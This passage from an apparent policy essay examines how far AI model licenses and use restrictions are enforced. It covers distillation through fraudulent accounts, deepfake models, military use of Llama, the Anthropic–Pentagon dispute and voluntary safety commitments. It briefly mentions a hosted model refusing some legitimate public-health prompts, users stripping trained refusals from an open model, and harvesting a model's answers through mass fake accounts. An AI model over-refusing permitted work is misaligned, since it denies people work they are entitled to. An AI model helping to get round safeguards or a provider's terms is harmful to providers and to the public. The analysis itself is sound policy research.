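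Even a perfect watermark identifies only the model. In the neighbor's case, it might raise the chance of detection from 5% to 50%, and the expected penalty from 50 cents to $5. Someone would still have to find the employee, show a loss and win in court. McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to give up on tracing and instead weaken their models in certain domains, so that users can't easily break the license there.

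### Suspended accounts

A provider of hosted access can skip most of these steps because it can find violations in its own records and close the accounts without going to court. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts for breaking its usage policies. Developers of open-weight models can't produce a comparable figure because they don't have such records.

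| Step | GPL program in a device | Forbidden use of open weights | Forbidden use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A buyer opens the box or examines the firmware | Usually impossible unless the result becomes public | The provider searches its own logs |
| Identification | The brand is on the product | The output doesn't name its maker | The account is known, but its owner may have used a false name |
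| Successful claim | Good record in Germany and in US settlements | No known lawsuit | No lawsuit needed |
| Penalty | Source code, costs, sometimes a sales ban | Little or nothing to recover | Loss of the account |

Quick suspensions can harm innocent customers. A provider investigates and judges its own dispute, and a security researcher whose prompts resemble an attacker's can lose access before anyone hears their explanation. Suspension is also a small penalty for people who can easily open another account, so it deters established customers much more than the people a provider worries about most. A business that has built its product on one provider's model may lose its income when its account closes, while a fraudster loses a monthly fee and some time.

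### Distillation by six Chinese companies

Distillation is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so Anthropic had to identify the accounts as a group before suspending them could have much effect.

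On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

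In this dispute, detection worked, and the providers could name the companies they suspected. They turned to the government because winning in court and collecting damages would both be difficult. A US court might hold that copyright law preempts a ban on using a model's answers to train competitors, and Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. If the providers had a 20% chance of winning and then a 5% chance of collecting, a $1 billion claim would have an expected value of $10 million.

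The advisory imposed no penalty either. But a government can restrict exports, bar a company from public contracts or raise the matter in trade talks, all without first proving a breach of contract. It will use those powers when the violation affects its own interests, such as competition with China. A photographer who wasn't credited, or a researcher whose model somebody used for harassment, can't expect security agencies to take up the case.

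## Whether use restrictions stop dangerous uses

A ban that no court has enforced can still change what people do, because some people follow rules even when nobody is likely to sue them. A company with a compliance department, a careless developer, a determined criminal and a state have different reasons to follow a license, so we can infer little about the others from evidence about one of them.

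### Four kinds of user

In a large company, someone usually reads a license before engineers may use the model. Suppose a bank wants a model to reject loan applications automatically, and its lawyer finds that OpenRAIL-M prohibits fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. If the lawyer cancels the project or insists that an employee make the final decision, the restriction has worked as its drafters hoped. But the lawyer can also tell the engineers to use an Apache-licensed model, which has no such restriction, and the bank can still reject applications automatically.

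The little evidence available suggests that companies often switch to another model. Google cited feedback from developers when it dropped Gemma's prohibited uses, so some developers had probably read the terms and looked elsewhere. No company seems to have said publicly that a model license made it abandon a harmful project, though few would disclose that they had planned one.

A careless developer, who means no harm but hasn't read the license, might build a symptom checker without knowing that the model's license prohibits medical advice. Only a warning, such as a form before the download or a message from the platform, can alert this developer to the restriction. Wang and colleagues found that some developers correct a license after a warning, but that correction doesn't change what the application does. Most careless developers never see AI-specific terms, because these terms so rarely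 reach applications.

A determined criminal has already accepted the risk of prison, and a license adds only a small risk of a civil lawsuit. Criminals can also pick a model without use restrictions. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to fraudsters in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model under the Apache license. A license is more likely to hinder criminals indirectly, if a website cites it when removing their tools.

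Governments are hard to sue. In the United States, copyright owners can claim money from the federal government but can't get an injunction against it, and foreign governments are even harder to sue. A government still has a reason to follow a license if its own procurement rules require it to, if a breach would embarrass it, or if it wants the developer's next model.

### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

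Sexual deepfakes are among the best-documented misuses of open-weight models. Stable Diffusion's license bans harassment, but people have widely adapted the model to make sexual pictures of real women.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted adapted models that anyone could download, starting with those that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024. Four fifths were adapters, which, according to guides, a person could train in about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Some uploaders needed only 20 pictures of their subject.

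Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted individual women, mostly actors and musicians. But more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one model each, while one had shared 975. Users had tipped the uploaders only about $1,500 in total, so tips can't have been the main motive.

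The researchers then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. (Flux is a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs.) They left out rarely downloaded models and labeled the other 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions. About 96% of the models that depicted a real person depicted a woman.

| Model family | Site | Models examined | Made to depict a real person | Share |
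|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux | Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Flux | Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

These figures don't count license violations. The researchers called any model of an identifiable person a deepfake model, though such a model can also make harmless pictures. For ethical reasons, they didn't generate any pictures themselves. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid more explicit tags. If one download in a hundred led to one sexual picture, there would be almost 150,000 such pictures.

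Hawkins and colleagues sorted the models by family, not by license. The most popular Stable Diffusion versions had OpenRAIL licenses with the ban on harassment. Black Forest Labs released one version of Flux under Apache and the more popular one under a noncommercial license that prohibited breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Flux had a higher share of deepfakes, but it also made more convincing pictures and was easier to customize, so the difference doesn't show that OpenRAIL's ban worked. Flux's release in August 2024 coincided with a jump in new "Celebrity" models.

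The sites' own rules explain some of the differences better than the licenses do. The share of Stable Diffusion models that were deepfake models was about 40 times higher on Civitai than on Hugging Face, though the licenses were much the same. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai allowed models of real people if the sample pictures weren't sexual. But the rules can't explain the whole gap, because the two sites also attract different users, and for Flux models the share was only about 2.4 times higher on Civitai.

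Civitai enforced its ban on child sexual abuse material much more strictly. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce such material, and the researchers found no models made for photorealistic pictures of minors. Much of that material is illegal almost everywhere, and Civitai had publicly committed to keeping it out. Both kinds of model came from the same base models, so the license doesn't explain the difference in enforcement.

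In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. The company was under pressure from payment processors, which could stop it from accepting credit cards, and it also cited new laws. That July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A ban by one host can make a model harder to find while it remains available on another.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

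Many people who want a fake nude picture upload a photograph to a "nudifying" website that runs the model for them, so they don't download one themselves. San Francisco's City Attorney announced a lawsuit against the owners of 16 such sites on 15 August 2024 in *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

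The city relied on laws against nonconsensual and child pornography and on California's unfair competition law. It didn't need to prove which model a site used, whether the owner had accepted a license or whether copyright covers model weights.

San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reported that ten of the most-visited nudifying sites were offline or no longer accessible in California by 2 June 2025. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. Some companies that register website addresses helped the city take sites down. A model developer could have asked the same companies for help, but they have more reason to listen to a public authority that is already suing.

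San Francisco's lawsuit hasn't ended the nudifier business. The city had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers by February 2026, and Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026) reported that such services were still making money. Several of the remaining defendants were foreign companies. Legal experts quoted in Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) also warned that the litigation could lead to First Amendment challenges.

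Even so, the city achieved more against these sites than any licensor is known to have done. The nearest private equivalent was Meta's lawsuit in Hong Kong in June 2025 against the company behind the CrushAI nudifying apps. Meta sued over advertisements the company kept placing on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta could see them, not over a model license. That year the US Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

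### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had used an early version of Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. Six researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's main research academy, had described it in a paper that June. They trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so it could answer questions and help process intelligence. The paper didn't say whether the army had put the tool into service.

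Meta's acceptable-use policy prohibited military uses, warfare and espionage. The company said that any use by the PLA was unauthorized and that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. Meta had no account to close, and suing Chinese military researchers would have been futile. Outsiders learned of the breach only because the researchers had published a paper about it.

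A few days later, Meta announced that US defense and security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. This was an exception to its policy, which still contained a general ban on military use. Meta later extended the exception to allied governments, so permission for military use now depended on which country's armed forces wanted it.

The exception is also indirect evidence that the ban had influenced companies with legal departments. American contractors had a reason to want Meta's permission before they put Llama into military products. The PLA's researchers had used Llama without permission, so for a time the restriction may have held back the American armed forces more than the Chinese ones.

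The closest later case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose early license prohibited military use "in any way". The company had moved its main models to the MIT license by October 2025, when Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek. If the PLA used the newer models, it therefore didn't violate a ban. It is unclear whether the older ban ever affected Chinese military research.

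### Weapons, cyberattacks and irreversible harm

Open-weight licenses differ widely on the most dangerous uses. Meta's policy for Llama 4 prohibits malicious code and uses connected with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and Amazon's license for Ergo bans cyberattacks. Stable Diffusion's original license doesn't mention weapons and relies on its general ban on breaking the law. The Apache and MIT licenses, used for models such as Gemma 4 and most Qwen models, have no such bans. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache license, along with a very short policy in which users agree to obey the law.

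The missing bans may make little difference, because people who plan mass attacks are determined criminals who are unlikely to obey a license. Suppose a million people download a model and five of them want to use it in an attack. If only the other 999,995 obey a ban, it prevents no attacks, because they never planned any.

Licenses also rely on remedies after a breach. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits over harm with safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. He argued that the threat of a lawsuit works badly when the person responsible could not pay for the damage or would probably not be sued. If an attack causes $10 billion in damage and the attacker owns $50,000, even a successful lawsuit recovers at most 0.0005% of the loss.

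A late remedy still has some value in a harassment case, because a court can order the harasser to delete the pictures, pay the victim and stop making more. But no court order can reverse an epidemic or bring back a patient who died because a cyberattack shut down a hospital. The standard license penalty is loss of the right to use the model, which achieves nothing once the attack is over.

Precautions taken before release don't depend on the user's cooperation. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a version of it to be as capable as possible of biological and cyber misuse. The company released the original model after concluding that even the retrained version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to publish the weights. Refusals trained into a model offer less protection because users can remove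 them, as they did with Ergo.

A developer can switch off a hosted model, but not copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The order required an export license before any foreign person could use the hosted models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

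### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer should have more influence over a known customer than over people who download its published weights. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how much influence a developer has when the customer is very powerful. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

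The department had used a government version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, the department demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't been written to address the kinds of surveillance AI made possible.

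On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Defense Department around the same time.

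Anthropic had much less control than a provider of hosted access usually does. Once its models were running on the department's systems, the company couldn't read the prompts, change the models or shut them down. The government version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see those either. The court called the limits "purely contractual". Much like a developer of open weights, Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken them.

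Yet the department spent months trying to get the terms removed instead of quietly ignoring them. This is good evidence that a written limit can matter to a state that expects its officials and contractors to follow contracts. The department also wanted more from Anthropic than the models it already had. Even after the break, US agencies discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

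It is less clear that the limits prevented any dangerous uses. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If it did want either, it could use another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it backed away from this claim when the evidence showed the company had no access to deployed models.

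On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The second statute defines a supply chain risk partly as manipulating a system to deny or disrupt its operation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority saw no need for a hostile motive and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

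Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs who act by deception. She objected that the majority would treat a contractor as a risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considered unreasonable. If she describes the majority's position correctly, a company looks more dangerous the better it can enforce its limits, which gives military suppliers a reason to write limits they can't enforce, or none at all. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, expects the ruling to create uncertainty for other suppliers.

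The department's supporters also have a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, contends that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't wait for a company's approval in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But this is mainly a reason to choose a different supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

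On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department may continue to remove Claude from its systems.

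Control of access is therefore most useful against customers who can't retaliate. Anthropic loses almost nothing by suspending a fraudster's account. In this dispute, it risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and, by its own estimate, other contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller company might have had to give in.

### The case for restrictions

Advocates of use restrictions could fairly object that the restrictions shouldn't be judged by whether they stop determined criminals and foreign armies. Hardly any rule stops such people, yet societies still prohibit fraud. A restriction that makes a bank keep a human in charge of loan decisions does some good even if criminals ignore it. Contractors needed Meta's exception, which suggests that companies do sometimes obey.

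Restrictions can also help the websites that host models. An employee who removes a harassment model can point to a term that the uploader had already accepted, which makes the decision look less arbitrary. This is more useful to small sites that haven't written detailed rules than to large hosts, which have their own policies and don't need the help. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive forum, although the underlying model's Apache license didn't restrict how it could be used.

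A third argument is that licenses state norms that legislators may later adopt, but the dates don't clearly support it. OpenRAIL-M's restriction on uses in law enforcement, asylum and the administration of justice resembles a list of high-risk uses in the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft came out more than a year before the license, so any influence probably ran from the draft to the license. The license did bring those concerns to developers outside Europe years before the act took effect.

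### Costs to legitimate users

The people most likely to obey a restriction are also the most likely to have a good reason for the forbidden use. A hospital might want a model to draft medical advice for a doctor to check, and a police artist might want to show how a missing child would look ten years later. OpenRAIL-M, read literally, could prohibit both. Suppose a model's license forbids uses that 200 people want for legitimate purposes and 20 want for harmful ones. If 80% of the legitimate group and 10% of the harmful group obey the license, it stops 160 legitimate users and two harmful ones.

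Use restrictions are a particular problem for safety researchers, who often have to produce the harmful behavior they study. Building a detector for fake nude pictures requires examples, and testing a model's safeguards requires trying to get around them. Meta's policy for Llama and Amazon's license for Ergo both prohibit circumventing safeguards. A university lawyer might reject such research even if neither company would object to it.

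This risk is more immediate with hosted models, because the provider can close a researcher's account. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. A clause allowing good-faith research would remove much of this risk from open-weight licenses too, though some attackers would claim to be researchers.

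Technical restrictions can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model suitable for public health work. A developer of open weights could grant a similar exception in writing, but the user would have to know whom to ask and wait for an answer.

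### How to measure an effect

Nobody has shown how much harm use restrictions prevent, because the studies so far count models, labels and downloads without a comparison group. A platform such as Hugging Face could run an experiment by randomly choosing half of the people who download an image model and showing them its ban on harassment in a short message they must accept. Researchers would then compare how many people in each group later publish models of real people without consent.

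About 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion models in the deepfake study depicted a real person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that share to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need only about 5,800 people in each group, each publishing one model. They would have to randomize by person rather than by model, because a single uploader can publish hundreds of models. They should also check other sites for the models, since a warning might only persuade people to upload elsewhere.

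This would test whether people respond to a visible ban, which isn't quite the same as testing the ban itself. Researchers could test the ban itself by studying license changes. When Google moved Gemma to the Apache license, for example, researchers could have tracked the uses that its old license prohibited and compared the change with that for a similar model whose license stayed the same. But Google released a more capable model at the same time, which could also have changed how people used Gemma.

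Meta's terms for Llama 4 offer a cleaner test of whether companies obey license restrictions. They grant rights to the image-reading versions of the model to companies elsewhere but not to those based in the European Union. If EU companies use these versions much less than comparable American companies do, and the gap is smaller for similar models without that restriction, the license has probably changed their behavior. But a regional ban is much clearer than a ban on disinformation, so the result would be an upper estimate of compliance with most behavioral-use clauses.

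Researchers could interview compliance departments and ask for records of every project in which a model's license raised a concern. They would note whether the company dropped the project, added a safeguard, obtained permission or switched models. Companies might share these records if the researchers promised to keep them anonymous. Biological attacks can't be studied this way because they are too rare for researchers to detect a difference between licenses.

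## What carries over to voluntary AI commitments

AI developers and website owners also make voluntary rules without using licenses. Developers have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, and site owners publish files to ask automated visitors to stay away. Since 2025 developers have also been able to sign a European code of practice.

The licensing record suggests five questions to ask about voluntary AI commitments: who gains by adopting them, whether there is a ready default (like the license that npm filled in), whether outsiders can see a breach, who can complain about it, and who can exclude the violator. Unlike a license violator, a company that breaks a safety promise doesn't lose a permission, so the penalty has to come from somewhere else.

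| Question | Company safety commitments | Preferences about training data | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains by adopting? | Companies that want a good reputation or hope to avoid new laws | Site owners; companies that collect data gain little | Developers who must show that they comply with the AI Act |
| Is there a ready default? | No, each company writes its own text | Yes, a short standard file | Yes, one text for everyone |
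| Is a breach visible? | Rarely, since most of the conduct is internal | Visits appear in the site's logs; later use of the data doesn't | Partly, through documents that regulators can demand |
| Who can complain? | Anyone, but the company needn't answer | The site owner | Regulators, and developers who build on the model |
| Who can exclude a violator? | Usually nobody | The site owner, by blocking visits | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

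### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models, protect unreleased weights and report what the models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

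The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17%.) They did best on marking AI-generated pictures and sound, where the average was 92%, but most of the eight companies that don't make models for generating these got full marks automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%.

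These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, but describing the protection in detail could help a thief. A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed what a company did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. Likewise, people who choose their own license tend to pick terms they would have been happy to follow anyway.

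The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. For future promises, the researchers recommend specifying what evidence would show that each one was kept and having companies report on each, for instance after six months.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risks and explain what each company will do if a model reaches them. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The British government was still adding signatories to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025.

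Checking whether a company has published a framework is as easy as checking whether a photograph has a credit line. But eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Easy checking made little difference here because nobody had the power to do anything about a missing framework.

### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

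The other twelve companies published frameworks of very uneven quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks state that the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, so an outsider can hardly accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't take that step. They also don't make clear who has the final decision.

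The researchers set a demanding standard for a young industry, and they scored texts rather than behavior. But they found that a company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. This is an argument for a common text, like the Creative Commons licenses, that companies could start from and add to.

A common text would also be harder to weaken. A photographer can stop offering a picture under a Creative Commons license but can't withdraw the license from people who already have the picture. A company that writes its own safety framework, however, can change a limit just before its next model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. They recognize that companies sometimes have good reasons for a revision, but without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell an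 improvement from a retreat.

The pledge to pause has weakened most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can compare the old and new pledges. The index's panel of seven experts gave no company an overall grade above C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

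The US government has since obtained another set of promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a document that President Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Basu summed up part of these terms as "police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

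This accord at least has deadlines. The White House said the signatories would hire outside auditors by 31 December, after officials from the administration's AI task force met with them (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor would let at least one outsider see conduct that is otherwise invisible. How much this helps depends on whether the auditor can publish unfavorable findings about the company paying it.

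In October, the administration's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Internal failures at AI companies have no outside witnesses, whereas GPL violations can be discovered by buyers.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

A *crawler* is a program that visits websites and copies their pages, for instance to build a search engine or collect training data. Since 1994, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. The file is only a request, and the crawler's operator decides whether to follow it.

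Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well crawlers complied with robots.txt on a busy website at their university. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first left almost everything open. In the second they asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, in the third they asked most crawlers to keep to one section of the site, and in the fourth they asked most to stay away entirely. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the limit and 26% with the ban.

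Compliance with the ban varied widely among crawlers. Crawlers that collect AI training data complied 77% of the time, and AI search crawlers 35%. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which both collect training data, obeyed the ban completely, while ByteDance's Bytespider almost never did.

Public promises predicted compliance fairly well. The researchers list 28 crawlers, 18 of them run by operators that had promised to respect robots.txt. Of those 18, 11 complied with the complete ban in more than 90% of their requests. None of the ten without such a promise reached 40%. Some operators of the seven crawlers that fell short despite a promise may have an excuse, since a few of these crawlers only fetch a preview when somebody shares a link, and other programs can pretend to be a well-known crawler.

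This is much better than the record of AI-specific license terms, which almost never reached applications. One reason is probably that a company training on billions of pages loses little by skipping one university's website. Companies would lose more if most good sites refused, and might then comply less. Another reason is that the crawler gets the terms directly from the site, so no intermediary can drop them.

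The results come from one site and cover only crawlers that identify themselves. In the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 crawlers never opened the file. Site owners can also block a crawler's network addresses, although operators can switch to new ones. The internet company Cloudflare blocks crawlers this way for many sites, and in July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. A month later it accused the search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers and removed them from its list of verified bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation. A photographer has no similar way to stop people from copying a picture.

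Creative Commons proposed a more detailed set of preferences, called *CC signals*, in June 2025. Someone who maintains a large collection of texts or pictures could ask AI developers for credit alone, or for credit plus one of three things: support for the collection, a contribution to the wider community of people who share such material, or openness of the resulting AI system. Like the Creative Commons licenses, the signals offer a small set of options, but they are mostly requests because copyright may not cover training.

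Some of these requests would be easier to monitor than others. A museum knows whether it has received money, and anyone can see whether a chatbot names its sources. But the museum can't tell from a model's weights whether the developer used its collection. Nobody seems to have measured compliance with CC signals yet, and experience with earlier signals isn't encouraging. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research showing that few sites use NoAI, a tag that asks AI developers not to train on a page.

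### The EU code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which pose "systemic risk" under the act, must also assess and reduce that risk. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

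Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to everyone, and a developer who doesn't sign must find another way to show compliance. Signing is therefore the easy choice for a company that wants to sell in Europe, a practical advantage the White House promises never had. The Future of Life Institute's index of nine companies lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as full signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position.

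The act also covers complaints and exclusion. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order it off the market. These penalties are for violating the act, so refusing to sign doesn't protect Meta from them.

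Even so, a signature is weak evidence of a company's quality. Mistral signed both the EU code and the Seoul promises, but it hasn't published a safety framework and came last in the institute's ranking. Signatories to the code submit their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public can't read.

The code also gives robots.txt more force. Signatories of its copyright chapter agree that their crawlers will follow the file. EU copyright law already let owners forbid most commercial text and data mining of their online works, if the objection was machine-readable. A site owner in Europe can therefore use the same lines in robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away and to legally reserve rights.

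### License terms that the law requires

Legislators can also add a penalty to a license. California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden label in the output, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. A company that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the labeling function. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

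Most licensors ignore violations, but the California act makes it illegal for them to ignore violations they know about. The penalty is $5,000 a day, so a licensor that waits 30 days after the deadline could owe $150,000. Government lawyers collect the penalty, and their claim doesn't depend on whether copyright covers the weights.

The rule works much better for a business customer with a contract than for a stranger who has downloaded a file, because the company can't monitor the stranger or stop them from using it. The rule also fits badly with the Apache license, which grants permissions irrevocably and doesn't require anyone to keep a labeling function. A developer covered by the act may therefore have to choose a more restrictive license.

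California amended the act in 2025, postponing its start from January to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment also bars websites that offer generative models for download from knowingly hosting ones that lack the required labeling. This addresses part of the download problem, because a large host is much easier to find than the people who use its files.

Henderson and Lemley are skeptical of using private terms in place of regulation. They would prefer statutes that distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the bad ones directly. For deepfakes, direct restriction is simpler, as San Francisco's lawsuit against the nudifying sites showed. A required license term makes more sense for something like a hidden label, because the developer builds the label and can require business customers to leave it intact.

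California has treated safety frameworks in a similar way. Under a separate law, SB 53, large developers must publish a framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of it. Companies still choose what to promise, so the penalties give them a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and wording such as "may consider" is unlikely to make that clearer.

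### Rewards for an open license

Governments can reward a license instead of requiring it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers don't have to prepare most of the technical documentation for a general-purpose model if they publish its weights and architecture under a free and open source license. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

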